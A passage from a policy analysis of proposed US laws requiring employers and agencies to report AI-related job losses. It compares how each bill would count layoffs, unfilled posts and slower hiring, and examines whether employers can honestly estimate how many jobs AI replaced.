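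The bill sets no penalty for failing to report or for reporting falsely. Listed companies that published false numbers might have to answer to their shareholders, but a private company that ignored the form would face no consequences under the bill. The House's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), which Representative Steven Horsford introduced in June, has the same terms.

In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Mark Warner, 2025), Hawley said that experts expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20 percent within five years. The case for the bill does not depend on that forecast, since quarterly counts would also be useful if they showed that job losses were small.

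### An AI statement on layoff notices

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would amend the WARN Act. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff that requires notice, the notice would have to give:

- a statement that AI was a substantial factor;
- the type of AI and how the employer uses it;
- an estimate of the percentage of the job losses attributable to AI;
- anything the employer did beforehand to retrain its staff.

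The bill would require the Department of Labor to issue guidance within 300 days on when AI is a substantial factor and how to estimate the percentage. The disclosure duty would begin a year after enactment. The guidance would be an advantage over California's law, which leaves "substantial part" undefined. But workers could check the job functions on a California notice more easily than a percentage.

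The amendment would apply only to a "mass layoff", which the WARN Act treats separately from a plant closing. An employer that closed a call center and gave all its work to a chatbot would have to give notice but not include an AI statement. Closings made up about half of the events in 2001 that GAO judged to require notice, so this wording would leave out a large share of the notices that states receive. Congress could fix this by adding plant closings to the amendment.

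The bill would also keep the federal thresholds for layoff notices. A company that dismisses 300 of the 1,200 people at one site does not have to give notice of a mass layoff, so it would not have to make a statement about AI.

Employers would meet the requirement by making a good-faith statement and estimate, which protects an honest employer whose percentage turns out to be wrong. The amendment adds no penalty of its own, so an employer that left AI out altogether would face, at most, a lawsuit in which workers had to prove that AI had been a substantial factor. Employers would still send the notices to the states, and the amendment does not direct the states to forward them, so the department that wrote the guidance would not see how employers applied it.

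A House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes the same disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. It would protect good-faith estimates in the same way, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

A separate House bill, the Fair Warning Act (H.R. 5761), would require notice when a site or unit closes and at least five people, down from 50, lose their jobs within 30 days, according to Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026). A mass layoff would mean ten people at one site within 90 days or 250 across the country, regardless of their share of the workforce. Remote workers would count, according to Allwork.Space's *House Democrats Propose First Major WARN Act Overhaul Since 1988* (2026).

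These thresholds would cover nearly all the layoffs that employers can now make without notice, including the 300 at one site and the 20 at each of ten offices. If Congress passed both bills, employers would have to state AI's role in layoffs as small as ten people. The drawback would be many more notices, from employers that now rarely file one.

### Measuring AI's effect without asking each employer to report

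In JOLTS, a drop in one insurer's hiring appears only as part of the total for the whole industry. The U.S. Senate's *AI DATA Act* (2026), which Mark Kelly introduced with Jim Banks and Todd Young, would require a similar monthly employer survey that groups openings, hires, quits and layoffs by occupation and area as well as industry. If insurers as a group stopped replacing claims handlers who quit, the figures would show it within months, without managers having to admit it.

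Detail of this kind needs a large sample, because a survey that divides its answers by industry, occupation and area may have only a handful of employers in each group. Many employers would also have to start sorting their departures by occupation. The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary", but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The Mass Layoff Statistics program closed in 2013 because its funding ran out.

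The AI DATA Act would also require the Census Bureau to use BTOS for ten years to ask firms how AI is changing their hiring, departures, openings and demand for particular occupations, and to publish the answers every quarter. The bureau already planned to ask more such questions, but a law would make it harder for a later administration to drop them. The bill would add a regular household survey of how people spend their time, add new groups of people to long-term surveys, and require an annual report that combines all these sources. Todd Young's office (2026) identifies the long-term surveys as the existing National Longitudinal Surveys.

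The U.S. House of Representatives' *AWARE Act* (2026) is narrower. The version drafted by its sponsor, Tim Walberg, would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to begin collecting "full and complete statistics" on AI use within 18 months. Its findings list AI's effects on hiring, vacancies, hours and contracting among the things that current programs measure poorly, but the section directing the bureau mentions only AI use. The CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts* lists those effects among what the bureau would have to report. The association may be describing the substitute text that the committee adopted before it voted.

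The committee approved the bill 19 to 14 on June 25, with one Democrat in favor. Bobby Scott, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that BTOS already asks employers about AI every two weeks (*Opening Statement of Ranking Member Robert C. “Bobby” Scott*, 2026). He added that the bill would give an underfunded bureau more work and no more money, at the expense of its employment and price figures.

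Scott's point about duplication is fair if the bureau would count only AI use, but weaker if it would measure AI's effect on vacancies and hiring, because the bureau runs the main survey of both. His point about money applies either way. Democrats will control the House from January, so a new version would probably need funding to get through the same committee.

Two other proposals rely on companies to volunteer information. The PREPARE Act would set up a program for AI developers and users to share anonymized data on AI use at work, and would bar the government from using the data for enforcement. The Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, from Warner and the Republican Ted Budd, would give the agencies 180 days to create a process for assembling the voluntary disclosures, FedScoop reports.

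Anonymized data would not support a study like Raymond and Dillon's, which had to match each firm's Copilot contract date with its hiring. To allow such studies, AI companies would have to give identified records to an agency that could do the matching confidentially.

*Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026), from Valerie Foushee's office, describes a smaller step, a GAO study of AI's effect on US jobs since 2022. Gaps in existing records would limit that study, as they did when GAO reviewed layoff notices.

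### Which job losses each bill would reach

The AWARE Act as drafted would measure AI use and no job losses. The other three would cover the main routes from AI to fewer jobs as follows:

| Route | Clarity Act | PREPARE Act's notice rule | AI DATA Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoff | Counted | AI statement, unless the site closes | Layoffs by occupation |
| Small layoffs | Counted | No | Layoffs by occupation |
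| Leavers not replaced | Counted as unfilled posts | No | Quits and hires by occupation |
| Slower hiring at a growing company | No | No | Openings and hires by occupation |
| Shorter hours | No | Only cuts of more than half for six months | Hours worked, from households |
| Fewer independent contractors | No | No | Perhaps, from households |
| Work withdrawn from a US supplier | If the supplier must report and knows that AI was the reason | If the supplier's layoff is large enough and it knows the reason | Supplier's layoffs and hires by occupation |
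| Work withdrawn from a foreign supplier | No | No | No |

The Clarity Act would at first require reports only from listed companies and federal agencies. The AI DATA Act would include far more employers, but its published figures would cover only groups of employers, not individual ones.

A company with 600 staff might, because of AI, lay off 60 people in a year and not replace another 100 who quit. If it is listed, its four quarterly reports under the Clarity Act would add up to 60 layoffs and 100 unfilled posts, provided it decided promptly not to fill them. If it is private, it might report nothing under that act. Under the PREPARE Act, it would make a statement about the 60 only if they all worked at one site and made up at least a third of its staff, and it would never make one about the 100. The AI DATA Act would add 60 layoffs and 100 quits to national totals, without showing that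 AI was involved or that they came from one company.

The PREPARE Act's most useful clause for state regulators may be an obscure one about wage records, which in most states don't include occupations. The bill would let the Census Bureau run small projects with states that add job titles or occupation codes to these records. A state with those codes could see that an insurer had lost 20 claims handlers and hired none. The bill would also have the bureau publish a trial series on how workers move between at least 15 occupations. However, it doesn't require the state projects and authorizes no extra money for the series, and the bureau could submit a report instead if it judged the series impractical.

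### What experts told Congress

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, assessed six bills introduced in Congress in the year to mid-March: the Clarity Act, the PREPARE Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. GovAI found that the bills mostly aim to improve data or support training. It questioned whether employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI's effects came suddenly.

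GovAI's doubt about attribution applies fully to the Clarity Act and to the PREPARE Act's notices. It applies less to the AI DATA Act, introduced after GovAI's cutoff, because counting hires by occupation doesn't require naming a cause. However, the counts alone would not show whether a change came from AI, offshoring or weak sales.

GovAI also recommended stronger unemployment insurance and labor policies that can expand as AI's effects grow. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October takes that approach. It would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Because the trigger is the jobless rate, no one would have to prove that AI caused a layoff. But the kind of job loss that researchers have found so far has little effect on that rate, so the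 trigger would do little for graduates whom employers never hired.

A Senate labor subcommittee chaired by Banks, who introduced the PREPARE Act, heard evidence on the bill on July 29, 2026. *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* reports that Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill and asked Congress to set standard definitions. She has a point, because the states that now ask about AI word their questions differently.

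The witnesses largely played down the risk of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center testified that the data on young workers in jobs exposed to AI fit slower hiring better than layoffs. She asked for wage records to include occupations and for a quick measure of new one-person businesses. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes skills-based hiring, warned that a company may lose the work that trains its future managers if it automates the demanding parts of its jobs.

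This testimony supports the survey and wage-record parts of the PREPARE Act more than its best-known provision, the statement attached to mass layoffs. If AI mainly slows hiring, that statement would miss most of AI's effect.

### What the Department of Labor already does

The Labor Department has done more to forecast AI's effect on jobs than to measure it. In a letter published by Todd Young's office, senators credited the Bureau of Labor Statistics with building AI into its employment projections and publishing case studies of particular occupations, but they considered federal data well behind private sources. They addressed the letter to the labor secretary and the heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, according to Government Executive (2026).

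The bureau's projections help students and training providers, but they are forecasts, so they cannot show whether an employer has already replaced anyone. Under the PREPARE Act, the department would show how uncertain the projections are by publishing a range of likely employment two, four and eight years ahead for at least 15 occupations. The range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the department's forecasts.

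The bill would also create an AI Workforce Research Hub in the department within 90 days. The White House's AI Action Plan called for such a hub in July 2025. The bill would put the hub's duties and deadline into law, but it provides no new money, and the requirement would end after four years.

### Whether Washington will override state reporting rules

As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes attempts to override them without legislation. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules can displace laws like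 Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

Of these measures, the order poses the larger risk to reporting rules. It asked the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information, and an employer that uses an AI system is arguably a deployer. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it before any court ruled, so the task force's legal theory remains untested.

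The main bills in Congress would not change the rules for employers. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, but Fisher Phillips notes that it did not affect laws on how employers use AI. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly keeps state rules for those who deploy or use AI, as well as laws that apply to everyone.

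California's and Connecticut's notice rules, and New York's bill, apply to companies as employers. A company that builds its own AI and then cuts staff, as Block did, would be both a developer and an employer, and might argue that it is exempt. The argument looks weak, because the same rule would apply to a company that bought its AI. In November Trahan proposed that federal law set a minimum and that any more protective state law remain in force.

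Little evidence so far supports the Business Council of New York State's prediction that Congress will make the state's report redundant. The federal reporting bills would not make it redundant, because the Clarity Act and the PREPARE Act's notice rule contain no clause overriding state requirements. A California employer could therefore have to judge AI's part in the same layoff twice, under two definitions of "substantial".

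## Can an employer say how many jobs AI replaced?

Every rule that makes employers report AI job losses assumes that they know the number. An employer knows how many people left and which AI systems it bought. To say how many jobs AI replaced, it also has to know how many people it would employ if it had not bought them:

jobs replaced by AI = staff the employer would have without AI − staff it has

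The number of jobs AI replaced is the difference between the staff a company would have needed without AI and the staff it has. Payroll records show the second figure, but managers have to estimate the first. The result can differ widely from the change in headcount. Suppose a software-support company has 1,000 staff, its work grows by 20 percent, and AI lets each person handle 15 percent more. The company now needs 1,043 people, so it hires 43 and lays off nobody. Without AI it would have needed 1,200, so AI replaced 157 jobs even though headcount rose.

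### One cut, several honest counts

Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers. In one year, claims fall by 10 percent, the company moves a tenth of the remaining work to a contractor abroad, and an AI system raises each handler's output by 15 percent. Without AI, the work left in the country would need 810 handlers (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9). With AI, it needs 704 (810 / 1.15), so the insurer cuts 296 jobs.

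By this calculation, AI replaced 106 people. A manager who looked at the AI system on its own would find that it lets 870 people do the work of 1,000, and would conclude that it replaced 130. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because AI saves less work when there are fewer claims. For the same reason, the job losses from the three causes, measured separately, add up to 330 (130, 100 and 100), more than the insurer cut.

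The legal standard moves the count much further:

| Standard for AI's role | Jobs the insurer could report |
|---|---|
| "In whole" | 0, because two other causes contributed |
| "In substantial part", read as more than half | 0, because AI accounts for 36 to 44 percent of the cut |
| "In substantial part", read as at least a third | 106 |
| "In part" | 296, if it counts every job in a cut to which AI contributed |

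California's new law, SB 951, uses two of these standards, applying "in whole or in substantial part" to layoff notices and "in whole or in part" to its definition of a hiring cessation.

The insurer also has to know that AI caused the 15 percent gain in output per handler. Output could have risen because the remaining staff worked harder, or because the least experienced had left. If AI accounted for only 10 of the 15 points, the company would have needed 771 handlers without it, and AI replaced 67 jobs instead of 106. Claims may also have fallen partly because of AI that other people use. If policyholders filed 10 percent fewer claims only because a chatbot had told them they weren't covered, the insurer would have needed 900 handlers in a world without AI, and the number of jobs lost to AI would be 196. The insurer can't learn from its own records whether chatbots reduced claims.

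### The objection and the managers' plans

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, opposed SB 951 partly because the draft's "caused in whole" test depended on a fact it called "nearly impossible to establish". It told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that economic conditions, budgets, restructuring and demand all interact with technology. The committee agreed that no layoff was likely to be due to AI alone, and widened the test to include layoffs caused in substantial part by AI.

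The amendment replaces a question whose answer is obviously no with one that requires an estimate. The Leadership Group cited New York's record, where no employer had blamed AI in a notice. New York's form did not require AI to be the only cause, so a looser test doesn't guarantee better answers. RCRC, which represents California's rural counties, said hiring presents the same difficulty, because a local agency weighs its budget, recruitment problems, demand for services and technology together when it decides whether to fill a post.

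The strongest argument that employers can estimate the number is that they often write down their reasons for staffing decisions. A manager requesting money for an AI system usually has to state the expected savings, often as a number of jobs. A hiring plan made before the system was introduced also provides an estimate of staffing without AI, and it was not written with government reporting in mind. The company in Anthropic's interviews that dropped most of its planned reviewer hiring could approximate the number of jobs AI replaced by comparing its original and revised plans.

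The March draft of SB 951 would have drawn on such records by requiring employers to justify using the AI tool and state its purpose, according to the Senate labor committee's analysis. Employers' groups objected that the bill's disclosures could expose trade secrets, vendor relationships and product plans.

Plans are imperfect evidence. A manager asking for money has reason to promise large savings, and a plan the insurer wrote before claims fell would overstate the staff it needed. Stated purposes can also be a poor guide to results. In a Bureau of Economic Analysis study that TechInformed describes, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. An employer that cuts jobs through attrition may have no plan. Plans are therefore most useful for large, deliberate cuts.

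### What happened when officials asked employers why

The best American evidence on how employers explain job losses comes from the discontinued Mass Layoff Statistics program. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2010* (2011) reports that employers cited automation as the reason for nine of 7,247 mass layoffs, which accounted for 1,002 of about 1.26 million job losses.

Officials got no reason for 1,263 of those layoffs, which together covered about 255,000 workers. Employers refused to answer in 320 cases, and in most of the others officials had probably failed to reach anyone who could. If automation had caused just 1 percent of these job losses, the total attributed to automation would have more than tripled. A small count of AI layoffs would be just as unreliable if many employers did not answer.

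The count also depends on which reasons for layoffs employers can choose from. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improvements to Mass Layoff Economic Reasons* (2007) announced four new reasons, including cost cutting to increase profitability, and warned that the new figures were not strictly comparable with the old ones. In 2010 employers attributed 39,577 job losses to cost cutting, and automation may have caused some of them.

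The bureau handled relocation differently. Until 2004, an employer could give moving work as its reason for a layoff. After that, officials asked every employer whose layoff was not seasonal whether it had moved work to another place or another company. An employer that blamed financial difficulty could then also report that it had sent work abroad. In 2010, employers confirmed moving work in 229 layoffs and attributed nine to automation.

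Employers had more trouble with the follow-up question of how many layoffs resulted from each move. They could not give a number for 117 (37 percent) of the 318 moves they identified. A relocation usually has a date and a destination, and often a contract. AI tends to spread through a team's work more gradually, so employers would probably find it harder to say how many layoffs resulted from it.

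Even when employers answer fully, their reports can miss most of an economic change. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) compares two measures of trade's effect on American jobs. From 2004 to 2011, employers in the mass layoff program attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to work moving out of the country. Later research, which compared industries by their exposure to imports, associated rising imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year.

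The two figures measure different things, since the program covered only large layoffs and a factory can lose sales to Chinese imports without moving any work abroad. But employers could also choose "import competition" as a reason, and they attributed only 9,679 job losses to it in 2008 and 1,199 in 2010. A furniture maker whose main customer had switched to a Chinese supplier may have reported a shortage of orders. The Congressional Research Service expects the same problem with AI, because an employer's need for workers also depends on the technology its customers, suppliers and competitors adopt.

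### Reasons to say too much or too little

Employers also have reasons to misstate what they do know. The same company may exaggerate AI's role to investors and play it down to its staff or to a state that might tax AI.

Consequences that apply only to AI layoffs push employers to understate AI's role. SB 951, as then drafted, would have attached extra duties to these layoffs, such as the right to bid first for other jobs. The Leadership Group called these duties "asymmetric" and presented them as unfair to employers. They would also have made the data less accurate, since an insurer with three causes to choose from would have had good reason to name one other than AI. The enacted law only adds some details to the notice, so employers have less reason to understate AI's role.

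A penalty for leaving AI out encourages employers to overstate its role instead. An insurer unsure whether 36 percent counts as "substantial" would find it safer to say yes, and so would employers whose AI systems had done very little. A state that wanted accurate figures would penalize false statements in both directions and attach as few other consequences as possible to the answer. The March draft of SB 951 would have let a court reduce the penalty for an employer that had investigated reasonably and in good faith, which would have given employers a reason to work out the answer and keep a record of how they reached it.

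The same draft would have let anyone report an employer to the labor commissioner, provided they had documents such as executives' public statements, securities filings or shareholder reports. A company that told investors AI had replaced its staff would have risked a complaint if it did not tell the state. Employers' groups feared that any speculative news story would lead to claims.

### What an audit could check

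An auditor cannot observe how many people the insurer would have employed without AI either, but could check most of the figures behind the estimate. The company's records would show how many claims it received, how much work it sent to the contractor and how many claims each handler processed. The auditor would still have to judge how much of the 15 percent gain came from AI. If the company had run a trial in which some teams received the system months before others, comparing those teams would help.

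The California Assembly committee's July text would have let the labor commissioner issue citations to employers that broke the notice rules and examine their books and records. The enacted amendment does not include the power to issue citations.

A state could estimate how many employers answered wrongly by auditing a random sample. Suppose 500 employers file layoff notices and say that AI played no part. If the state audits 50 of them at random and finds that at five of them an AI system now does the work of the people who left, it can estimate that about 50 of the 500 answers were wrong. Five cases are too few for a precise figure, but the estimate would be much better than accepting or rejecting every answer. Employers that knew they might be audited would also have more reason to answer carefully.

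If reports are confidential, officials can still ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with payroll records. Anonymous reporting removes any risk to the employer, but officials could not check the reports, identify employers that had failed to report, or send help to the workers. Neither arrangement helps an employer that doesn't know how many jobs AI replaced.

### Causes, facts or linked records

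A reporting rule does not have to rely on employers' views about causes. Governments could collect only facts, or leave the estimate to statisticians.

| Design | What employers report | Hardest part | What officials learn about one employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated causes | Jobs lost because of AI | Estimating the staff needed without AI | The employer's own opinion |
| Facts only | Headcount by occupation, posts left unfilled, AI systems in use | Defining each item | Whether staff fell where AI arrived |
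| Linked records | Whether and how they use AI | Finding comparable employers | Nothing, since the estimates cover groups |

**Stated causes.** The California and Connecticut laws, New York's bill and the federal Clarity Act take this approach. It is the only one of the three that records what managers were thinking, which matters when a company cuts staff because it expects AI to do the work and the system then fails. It suits a notice to workers, who need to know what their employer believes is replacing them. It is a weak basis for a statewide total, since the insurer could honestly report anything from 0 to 296.

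If employers reported only facts, the insurer would list 1,000 claims handlers in January and 704 in December, an AI system for processing claims, a new contractor abroad and 10 percent fewer claims. Officials could then apply one formula to every employer. Their estimate of 106 jobs replaced by AI would still assume that AI produced the whole gain in output, but they would make the same assumption for every company.

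States could check headcounts against unemployment-insurance wage records. A growing number of states have added details such as job titles and hours to those records, according to Beech (2026), *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*.

Unfilled posts are hard to count. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 percent of online job listings were for positions that companies never intended to fill. An employer could leave such a listing up and report no closed vacancies. Counting departures and hires in each occupation would avoid this problem, because neither depends on what the employer advertises.

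AI use also needs a careful definition. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the survey of business leaders that put AI adoption at 78 percent found 54 percent for generative AI alone. Respondents may also overstate their use of AI to seem modern. A form could ask which business functions use AI and how much the employer spent to introduce it, the two measures linked to job cuts in the Census Bureau's survey.

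Like wage records, these facts would not show whether an employer replaced its staff or lost a client. It would help to ask employers a single question, modeled on the bureau's old one about moved work: does an AI system now do work that the departed employees did?

The Census Bureau has both kinds of data needed for the linking that Liya Palagashvili urged on Congress. Its surveys cover AI use, and its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program uses states' wage records to follow workers from one employer to another. Beech notes that the bureau has not linked the two. The Congressional Research Service says Census surveys can be linked to businesses' employment histories, so the obstacle does not appear to be technical.

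Statisticians would compare the firms that reported adopting AI with similar firms that had not. Suppose other insurers without AI also lost 10 percent of their claims and sent a tenth of the rest abroad. They would keep about 810 of every 1,000 handlers, compared with 704 at the adopters. Statisticians would use the comparison firms to estimate how many handlers the adopters would have kept without AI, which no single employer can observe, and managers would not have to name a cause.

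The method depends on finding similar firms, a problem that Raymond and Dillon avoided by using GitHub's contract dates. The comparison firms may also lose customers to rivals that use AI. If insurers without AI shrank for that reason, the gap between the two groups would understate the jobs AI eliminated. Comparing whole industries or regions, as the trade researchers did, would pick up more of that effect.

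The existing data would also limit the results. Few businesses answer the AI supplement, and the linked employment records arrive four to six months late and don't include occupations. Adding job titles to wage records would improve both this design and the collection of facts.

A state could use linked estimates to help interpret an insurer's report, though not to determine what that insurer had done. For example, if insurers that adopt a claims system typically end up with about 10 percent fewer handlers than similar companies, officials would have a specific reason to ask for the hiring plans of an insurer that has used the system for two years and reports no effect on its staffing.
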